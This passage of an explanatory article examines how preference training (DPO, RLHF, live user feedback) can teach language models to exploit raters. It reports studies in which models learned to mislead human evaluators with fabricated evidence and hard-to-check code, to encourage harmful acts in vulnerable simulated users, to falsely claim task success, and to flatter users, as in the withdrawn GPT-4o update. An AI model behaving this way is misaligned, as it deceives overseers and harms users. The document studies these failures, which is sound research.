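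This growth requires only one fixed set of labels. The formula also describes the model that DPO is designed to produce, so a bias in fixed pairs can grow the same way under DPO if the dataset is large and varied enough to measure the gap.

The average reward gap doesn't always predict whether training makes agreement more common. Suppose instead that nine out of ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so clumsy that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons, but the clumsy one pulls their average reward 0.09 below that of corrections. An extremely strong KL penalty would make agreement slightly rarer. But with $\beta = 1$, agreement rises from 20% to 25%, because training mostly eliminates the clumsy response and makes the others more common.

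Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in public reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on these prompts and decreased on the others, so answers became more truthful on most prompts. Even so, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

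The paper concludes that optimization "can amplify but does not create" the bias toward agreement. The experiment doesn't show how much of that bias came from people, because it measured reward models and not raters. Some of the high scores for agreement may be reward-model errors.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from increasing. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false claim. The penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the fraction above, or zero if that is negative. In the 55–45 example it is 0.2, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. The correction needs no new human labels, but it needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, and the researchers haven't yet tested it in training.

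### Training against a stand-in for raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to fool people it has never interacted with. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of a benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

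The question-answering experiments used two reward models, each fitted to existing human labels. One used 8,525 evaluations, made without a time limit, of arguments written by people or by GPT-4. The other used 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

They had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a third. In their pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so training instead rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

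The experiment used PPO to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder models with 7 billion parameters each. No human judged any output during training. It is therefore a case of reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model, except that the programming task used a fixed automatic test instead of a reward model.

After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the trained model or the starting one. The false-positive rate in the table is how often they approved a wrong output, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

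| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest programming tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing at random between the two answers. The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

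The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find. Training had never used the evaluators' tests, so the exploit learned on the two easy tests must have also worked on the people those tests were meant to imitate.

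As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on the correct answer or on all of the benchmark's tests. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than it had with imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, had made wrong outputs more convincing.

### A dispute about the experiment

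Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the code may explain much of the original paper's result. The question-answering model received fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Because the question-answering model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize one, training could improve little except the argument.

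Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report that reward hacking was already absent in this version, but define it as predicted reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition would exclude a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues reported.

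The human study wasn't repeated with the repaired model, so nobody knows how convincing its remaining errors are. If people accepted 70.2% of them, as in the original experiment, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of questions, since 28% of the model's answers are wrong. The figure is about 35% for the original trained model and 22% for its starting model. A model can therefore become much more persuasive when wrong without misleading people more often overall, if it also becomes more accurate.

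Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents. Lack of time is a real problem in labeling, but their own evaluators could consult the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

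The programming result seems more reliable. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues' experiment still shows that a model can learn to fool people without querying them. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training does this, because the effect was measured where honest improvement was difficult or impossible. The experiment also used small models from 2023 and 2024, and more capable models can find more right answers but also argue better for wrong ones.

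A 2026 experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect with an automated judge. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the verdicts of a language model that followed written criteria. They chose values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make the judge favor sycophancy. Criteria that emphasized these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that suppressed them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

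### From a model of people to people

Psychologists have tested this kind of transfer more directly. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) recorded how people played simple games and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer it. New participants then played against the adversary. The method resembles attacks on image classifiers that rely on training a substitute model, but the target is a person.

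In one game, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, each of which might give a reward. The adversary decided when each square would give one, and its goal was to make people choose one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward the target more often. It learned to place the target's rewards on turns when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose that square.

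In another game, participants had to press a key for most symbols but not for a rare one. The adversary could choose when the rare symbol appeared, but not how often. In the last game, participants could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return.

| Game | People behind the prediction model | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
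| Two squares | 484 | 157 | They chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with 50% for an even split |
| Key pressing | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random |
| Investment | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than it would have by repaying at random |

In the game with two squares, the adversary got the prediction model to make the choice it wanted 76.4% of the time. About three-quarters of its advantage over an even split therefore carried over to people. A good model of the target mattered, since an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data succeeded only 58.1% of the time when Dezfouli and colleagues tested it against the model of human players.

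None of the adversaries queried a person during training. Dezfouli and colleagues chose this design because training directly on people would have taken too long and too many trials. During play, however, the adversary in the game with two squares could respond to each new participant's choices. The key-pressing adversary could not, so it is closer to a language model whose finished answer a rater reads once. It had a real but modest effect of about two extra errors in 350 trials.

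These games have only a few possible moves, and the adversaries had explicit instructions to manipulate people. A language model can search far more outputs, and a reward model may predict people's reactions to some of them poorly. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly warn that their adversary can push the prediction model into situations that its data didn't cover. They suggest testing the adversary on people and, if it fails, adding the new data and retraining. That would be batched collection, and the fresh human answers could cover situations that the original data missed.

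Exploits that fool a model can also transfer very weakly to people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports experiments with images that were changed slightly to mislead neural networks. In one experiment, people chose the answer that the changes favored on only 52% of trials, while a neural network did so on 85.3%. Those networks had learned to classify images, whereas a reward model learns to predict people's choices, so exploits may transfer better from a reward model.

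### Outputs from a model that people have already approved

A fixed dataset can also contain exploits that other models found earlier. Many of the chatbots in Chatbot Arena had already learned from human approval when users compared them. So had GPT-4, which wrote some of the arguments used to train Wen and colleagues' first reward model. If one of these models had discovered an exploit through online collection, a model trained on its outputs may learn that exploit without any online collection of its own.

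Such an exploit need not be rare when training begins. Suppose developers first fine-tune their reference model on another model's answers, and this raises an exploit's share from 0.1% to 5%. If raters prefer the exploit three to one, as in the earlier example, DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ would then raise its share to 32%, compared with 0.9% without the fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning could pass on the exploit even if no preference label favored it. When both outputs in a pair use the same exploit, the label carries no information about it, but a model that imitates the preferred outputs would still learn it.

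More examples of an exploit can also help if the raters are careful enough to reject it. The effect of borrowed outputs therefore depends on whether the new raters share the old raters' weakness. None of these experiments isolates that effect. To test it directly, developers could collect two sets of pairs from the same outside model, one from before its training on human approval and one from after. They would then run DPO on each set and ask people with limited time to judge the results.

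### What DPO on fixed pairs rules out

DPO on a fixed dataset can't generate variations of a misleading argument and reinforce those that score well. This rules out both a search against live raters and the search against a reward model that Wen and colleagues ran. If nothing in the data points toward an exploit, the model can't learn from DPO that people would approve of it.

Training on a fixed dataset can produce an exploit that appears in the data only in a milder form. For example, labels that favor mild overconfidence can also make extreme overconfidence more likely. Some of the unlabeled outputs that gain probability under DPO might also fool people by accident, but training wouldn't favor the ones that do unless they resembled outputs that raters preferred.

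The evidence that DPO can learn a rater exploit is indirect. Wen and colleagues used PPO, and Shapira and colleagues used PPO or picked the highest-scoring of several responses. Neither group ran DPO on fixed pairs and measured how often people approved of wrong answers. The case rests on the biases in preference datasets and on the fact that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimal model when the reward is the same.

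A fixed dataset makes it easier for developers to have experts examine the pairs before training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often raters favor agreement with invalid claims and reweighting the data accordingly. This check can reveal a bias that DPO would learn from the labels. It is less useful against an exploit that reinforcement learning finds later, since the outputs that contain it may not exist when the experts check the data.

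## What happens to raters' own errors when they keep judging new outputs?

Fresh labels discourage a rater exploit only if the raters start to recognize it. There is little evidence on how often they do: one early comparison with human raters, an anecdote about a robot, and experiments that used language models in place of people.

### An early comparison with human raters

Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline collection by training GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels for each version. In the offline version, raters judged only outputs of the original model, and a single reward model learned from all the labels.

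In the online version, raters judged outputs of the original model first and then those of the changing model. After $n$ of the 2 million training outputs, the researchers required

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right]$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the number collected before training and $N$ is the final total. This schedule calls for three-quarters of the later labels in the first half of training. Each new reward model started afresh and learned from all the labels so far, while the language model carried on from where it was.

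To compare the finished models, three raters chose the best summary for each of 1,024 posts or articles, and the majority decided.

| Result | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred the online model to the offline model | 64% | 65% |
| Raters preferred the online model to human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Raters preferred the online model to the source's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
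| The online model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for the first result on Reddit posts and doesn't explain the difference.)

Online collection made no difference on two simpler tasks, in which the model continued a story in a cheerful or vivid style. With 5,000 labels per version, raters chose the online model 50% and 52% of the time. The researchers suggest that these tasks need very little data. The tasks may also offer fewer shortcuts, since raters don't need to check facts to judge whether a sentence is cheerful.

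The raters who compared the summarizers came from the same labeling service as the raters who had trained those models, so their preference for the online model doesn't show that it wrote better summaries.

### Why the summarizers copied

The online model's wins over human-written summaries look suspicious, because copying the first three sentences did even better, beating the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news articles. Some of the human summaries were weak, such as one Reddit user's summary of a long post as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Even so, Ziegler and colleagues concluded that raters were not measuring the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn.

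They offer two explanations. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions didn't penalize it. The original model sometimes copied, and its copies were accurate, so training reinforced copying. If so, the raters made no mistake and the instructions were at fault.

Copying did improve accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset themselves and counted how many made only claims that the source supported.

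| Model | Accurate on Reddit posts | Accurate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Model that imitated human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| The imitating model, trained further on 60,000 labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Online model | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The second reading is the rater exploit described earlier, in which raters save time by checking mainly for copied text. Unlike the first, it explains why raters preferred copies even to summaries that people had written. Both readings may be partly right.

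The copying grew from a habit the original model already had. It opened 1.3% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, and the trained model did so in 28.3%. For news articles the share rose from 10.4% to 77.6%. In both cases the odds grew about 30-fold, much as the odds of a rare exploit multiply in the earlier example. (The matching factor is probably a coincidence, because the two tasks used KL penalties of different strengths.)

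### Did online collection cause the copying?

The paper's text and tables don't give a copying rate for the offline model, and the accuracy check didn't include that model. The researchers report that it often wrote inaccurate summaries. Copied sentences were usually accurate, so this suggests that the offline model copied less. But they also found that reinforcement learning consistently made models copy more, so fresh labels can't be the only cause of the copying.

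The starting model greatly affected how much the final model copied. When Ziegler and colleagues started from the model that imitated human-written summaries, training on 60,000 labels produced a model that copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles. Raters preferred the model that copied more to this one 80% and 74% of the time, respectively, so they would presumably have rewarded more copying if this model had produced it. The two starting models had copied opening words about equally often, so a difference in copying at the start doesn't obviously explain the gap. Paraphrases may have competed better with copies when the model had already been trained to write them.

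Online collection also weakened the checks on raters. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, mixed in test questions whose answers trusted raters had already agreed on, and removed people who did badly. The test questions all used outputs from the original model, so they became distinguishable from the real questions as training changed the outputs in those. Raters could in principle have answered the test questions carefully and hurried through the rest. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels.

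Ziegler and colleagues say these difficulties kept them from detecting and penalizing the copying. If so, online collection can encourage rater exploits even without any advantage from adaptive queries, because it leaves less time to notice raters' errors. The offline labels had the same tight deadlines, but the test questions stayed indistinguishable from the others because every output came from the original model.

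Some evidence also suggests that the raters shared errors. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two raters agreed 46% of the time, a rater and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. Because the raters agreed more with one another than with the researchers who set the task, they may have been applying a different standard. But the paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between raters and researchers, so the gap between 46% and 38% may be a reporting error.

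In one accident, raters could do little about a problem they noticed during training. A coding mistake had reversed the sign of the reward while keeping the text fluent. Raters followed their instructions and gave sexually explicit text very low ratings. Because the sign was reversed, those ratings rewarded the model for such text, and it soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to stop a run.

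Their main remedy was to collect data in batches, which leaves more time for quality control between rounds. OpenAI's next summarization project also put much more effort into data quality and hired a few contractors to label the data, according to a forum summary, *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*.

Chance variation between training runs also weakens the comparison of online and offline models. With 1,024 articles, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points. But the online model with 60,000 labels lost to one with 30,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, and to one with 15,000 on 53% of news articles. More labels should not make a model worse, so chance variation in training can apparently shift a result by ten points or more. On news articles, the online model also scored about three points higher than the offline one on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries.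 The researchers warn that this gap may be largely noise, since they could not afford to repeat runs with human raters.

### A robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball

Two years earlier, a simulated robot had learned a clearer rater exploit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't tell the difference. They watched from a single angle, as *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a blog post about a paper on this problem, points out.

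Christiano and colleagues used this method for Atari games, so evaluators kept labeling throughout training. The system asked them to compare the pairs of clips for which its predictions were most uncertain. Evaluators who judged more clips from the same camera would have kept approving the false grasp. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the evaluators' view, which made depth easier to judge.

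The case shows that a model can learn to fool people while they are still judging it. But it is a single anecdote, with no label count and no offline version for comparison. An agent trained on a fixed set of clips from that camera might have learned the same trick if some of the clips showed the hand in front of the object.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated users rate a chatbot's answers in four settings, one of which gave the user a similar blind spot. The chatbot tried to book a ticket with a software tool, the tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure.

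| Setting | What simulated users tended to reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | No mention of an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the choice | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

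The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with safety training. Llama 3 also simulated most of the users, and GPT-4o-mini simulated those in the advice setting. The researchers collected ratings in batches and used no separate reward model. In each round, the latest model held new conversations and the simulated users rated its answers. In most runs, the researchers kept the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They then trained the model on these with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad instead of pairs.

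Such strict selection can spread an exploit quickly. If conversations containing the exploit always get the highest ratings, they will make up all the good examples even when they are only 6.25% of the conversations being compared.

The initial model behaved well almost everywhere, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The model explored only through ordinary random sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest that training picked up small differences in ratings among answers that were still harmless. Adaptive search depends on this kind of step-by-step guidance. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

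Unlike experiments with a gold judge, these can reveal rater exploits because the researchers measured harm separately from the ratings. For most behaviors, they measured it using GPT-4o-mini with its own instructions. But they wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the results show how readily a model finds a weakness, not how many real people have it. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The main experiments also don't include a model trained on a fixed set of ratings, so they can't show how much the fresh ratings contributed.

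### When only a few raters are vulnerable

Most people seeking help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users were vulnerable and the rest rewarded good advice. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users, while treating the others appropriately.

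The careful majority's ratings don't override the minority's because the model can tell the two groups apart. Each conversation included background on the user, such as a tendency to follow advice without question. This background is part of the prompt, and under a KL penalty, the best mix of answers to a prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. Ratings from careful users raise the reward of honest answers to people like them. Those ratings affect answers to vulnerable users only to the extent that training generalizes from one group to the other. A smaller minority supplies fewer examples, which may slow learning, but its preferences still determine the best-rated answer for its own prompts. The effect persisted when the background described the two groups in other ways, so it didn't depend on labeling people as gullible.

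Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so an exploit has to work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves, because their messages can reveal who they are.

The researchers tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It also improved scores on standard safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. Those tests were a poor guide anyway, since scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed the same even when every user had been vulnerable, and with 2% vulnerable users they didn't differ from the initial model's.

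They then had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and discard those with harmful answers before training. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Screening often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that passed the screen. In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. This behavior is harder to detect, and it shows that a model can adapt to a filter and a rater at the same time.

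### When a fault comes with better answers

Raters can also reinforce a fault they don't like. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to give two kinds of response, in roughly equal numbers, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". Some were helpful and safe but kept making irrelevant mentions of "AI", while the rest were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

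GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, while only the rejected response did in 0.12%. Training on this dataset with either DPO or PPO raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 19.4% to about 100%. Training used no new labels, so offline collection was enough to produce this increase.

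When two responses were otherwise similar, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred the one with it 76.9% of the time. The preference for "AI" was therefore the reward model's error. The labels behind it were reasonable choices between the available responses, but preference labels don't record why a response won.

Human raters produced a similar pattern. Twenty people chose the best and worst of four responses to each of about 1,000 prompts. In 36.05% of cases, only the response they chose as best mentioned "AI", while in 1.31% only the worst did. This survey covered only the first round of labeling, and GPT-4.1 supplied all the training labels.

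Hahm and colleagues also sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew from one to 16, the share of responses with the word rose from 20% to 60%. The method also increased all nine other biases they tested, including praise for militarism, promotion of Nike and appeals to keep the model running. When responses with the word were only slightly better than the others, their share still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%, but it didn't rise when the two were equally good. The share also rose, from 45.4% to 97.2%, in a model that used the word regardless of the prompt rather than in response to a trigger phrase.

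Using an unbiased reward model to choose among this model's responses didn't help. Four public reward models all preferred responses without the word "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. But they selected responses with the word more often as the number of samples grew, because those responses were better.

The bias also spread to models without the built-in habit, though less strongly. The researchers trained a clean Qwen3 model and a clean Llama 3.2 model with PPO, using reward models fitted to the tainted dataset. At each model's highest win rate, the share of responses containing "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen3 and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama 3.2. These models could write good answers without the word, so the habit was less closely tied to reward.

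### Five rounds of relabeling

Hahm and colleagues then tested whether fresh labels would remove the bias. After each round, they took the best-performing model, had GPT-4.1 rank its responses to 2,560 new prompts, and added the results to the dataset. They then fitted a new reward model and restarted training from the initial language model.

The bias rose about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much more slowly in the fifth. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. The table shows how the dataset changed as it grew.

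| Which response mentions "AI" | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.21% | 28.52% | 22.48% | 18.32% | 16.88% |
| Both | 3.12% | 34.38% | 49.69% | 59.41% | 64.52% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 37.03% | 27.77% | 22.22% | 18.56% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

Most of the new pairs contained the word in both responses, and such a pair gives no direct evidence about it. Suppose that the reward model scores a response as $q + bz$, where $q$ is its estimate of quality, $z$ is 1 if the response mentions "AI" and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the bonus for the word. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses:

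$$(q_w + b z_w) - (q_l + b z_l) = (q_w - q_l) + b\,(z_w - z_l)$$

If both responses mention "AI", then $z_w = z_l = 1$ and $b$ cancels, so the label can't lower the bonus, however much the rater dislikes the word.

Assuming one pair per prompt, the percentages imply that the four later rounds added about 10,240 pairs. About 95% of these had the word in both responses, nearly 5% had it only in the preferred one, and almost none had it only in the rejected one. The number of pairs that favored the word therefore rose from about 2,110 to about 2,590, while their share of the dataset fell.

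Hahm and colleagues attribute the eventual suppression to this falling share. The new pairs may also have helped indirectly, by teaching the reward model to recognize quality among responses that all mentioned "AI", so that it relied less on the word. But in more than half of the first dataset's pairs, neither response contained the word, and those pairs hadn't prevented the bias. Quality improved more slowly in the fifth round because most of the restarted model's good answers still contained the word, so discouraging the word also discouraged good answers.

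The same cancellation affects rater exploits. If a share $p$ of the current model's outputs use an exploit, a random pair contains one output with it and one without it with probability $2p(1-p)$. That probability is 50% when half of outputs use the exploit, but 2% when 99% do. Raters who come to recognize the exploit may then have few chances to vote against it. Developers can restore those chances by pairing new outputs with outputs of the original model. Ziegler and colleagues included some comparisons of this kind, but their raters liked the copied summaries. In the experiment with "AI", responses containing the word would mostly have won such comparisons again, because the original model's responses without it were worse.

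Other remedies had a similar trade-off. Hahm and colleagues tried three methods designed to keep reward models from relying on irrelevant features. With PPO, the bias reached 100% under one method, but the responses beat the initial model's more than 90% of the time. Under the other two, the bias was lower, at 59% and 67%, but the responses won only 64% and 70% of the time. The researchers also tried to detect the problem by checking whether a model's responses to a prompt fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. Only 44% of the prompts this test flagged contained the trigger phrase.

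All of this depends on a link between quality and bias that the researchers built in deliberately. They leave open whether ordinary training produces such links.

### The experiment that is missing

To measure how much fresh judgments increase rater exploits, an experiment would need to give online and offline training the same number of labels, collect those labels from people, and check the finished models against a standard that doesn't depend on those people. None of the works cited here does all three.

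| Experiment | Online and offline with equal labels? | Labels from people? | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Small, and not for the offline model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Yes | No | No, the simulated rater also graded |
| Wen and colleagues | No online version | Yes, for the question-answering reward models | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues | No offline version in the main experiments | No | Yes, mostly by another language model |
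| Hahm and colleagues | No | Only in a survey | Yes, for the bias |

The summarization experiment comes closest to answering this question, but it did not measure accuracy and copying in the offline model's summaries. Those measurements would have shown whether the online model's 64% and 65% win rates came from better summaries or from more copying. Repeated runs would still be needed to separate either effect from chance.

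## What has training on live user feedback shown?

Companies with popular AI products can learn from their users as well as from paid raters. Users' reactions can serve as a reward in training or help developers choose which of several finished models to release. The published cases differ greatly in how quickly those reactions change what users see.

| System | How often reactions changed the model | Whose outputs people judged | Signal |
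|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Major updates every two or three months | Undisclosed for training; the new candidates in tests before release | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side choices, return visits |
| Meta AI | Once, in an experiment | The chatbot already in service | Heart reactions |
| Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | The current model | Accepted and rejected code suggestions |
| Cursor Composer | As often as every five hours | The current model | Users' responses to its coding work |
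| Models tested on Chatbot Arena | At least one choice before release | The candidate models | Votes between two anonymous answers |

None of these developers reports training a comparable model on a fixed set of user reactions, so these cases can't measure the effect of collecting new feedback. They can still show which kinds of output users approve of, and whether higher approval comes with worse outputs.

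Unlike paid raters, users giving live feedback have no instructions and can click for any reason. Calling a behavior a rater exploit therefore requires a separate standard, such as the developer's published rules or the user's own goal of getting working code.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

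OpenAI trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

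A made-up example shows how that could happen. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score by 1 point on the main signal and raises it by 2 on the thumbs signal, and training uses a weighted average of the two. Flattery then raises the overall score once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. If its weight starts at 25% and two changes each add 5 percentage points, either change alone leaves it below that threshold, but together they bring it to 35%.

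*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose this version. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares their reactions. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

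OpenAI's automated tests also gave good results, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users liked it.

The release finished on Friday, April 25, and some users complained immediately. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

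The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured users' approval, which had also helped train the model. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against this kind of evaluation.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also plans to give more weight to testers' impressions, invite some users to try models early, and base training more on long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction needs a better measure than return visits, which were also higher with HH.

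### Was adaptivity to blame?

There isn't enough public information to attribute this failure to adaptivity. OpenAI doesn't say which model's answers users rated with thumbs up or down, how old those ratings were, or whether more arrived during training. It also doesn't report a training run without the new signal. Training on a fixed set of old ratings could have taught the model to flatter users if those ratings favored flattery.

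The record does support a problem with the signal and its weight. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's internal investigation found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This explanation may be incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the previous version, which staff called GG, was sycophantic too. GG came out in March, before the April update added its new signal. But OpenAI's first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of its training, so GG may have learned from similar data.

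A *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, says that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Engineers kept relying on these signals for later updates, despite warnings from some staff. If each update used choices between the previous version's answers, this was a slower feedback loop, with preferences collected in batches and months between rounds. The quoted passages don't confirm whether the updates used choices from the previous version.

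It is easier to show that the choice of HH was adaptive. Users judged the candidates' own answers, and their reactions helped determine which candidate everyone received. If some candidates flattered people more than others, choosing the best-liked one would favor the more flattering ones. But this was a single round of selection, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the candidates' sycophancy.

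### Approval that outlasted the update

The GPT-4o update counts as a rater exploit by OpenAI's own standard, because users in the A/B test preferred the sycophantic version even though OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discourage sycophancy. But much of what people liked about GPT-4o was harder to classify. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) reports that by February 2026 some were trying to build their own copies of GPT-4o.

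These users knew the model well and still wanted it, so they weren't making a hasty choice they would later regret. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reinforce either a warm tone or false praise. A warm tone that people want after months of use isn't an exploit merely because a developer would have chosen a cooler one. Telling someone that a bad plan is brilliant is different, because the answer is wrong however much the person enjoys it.

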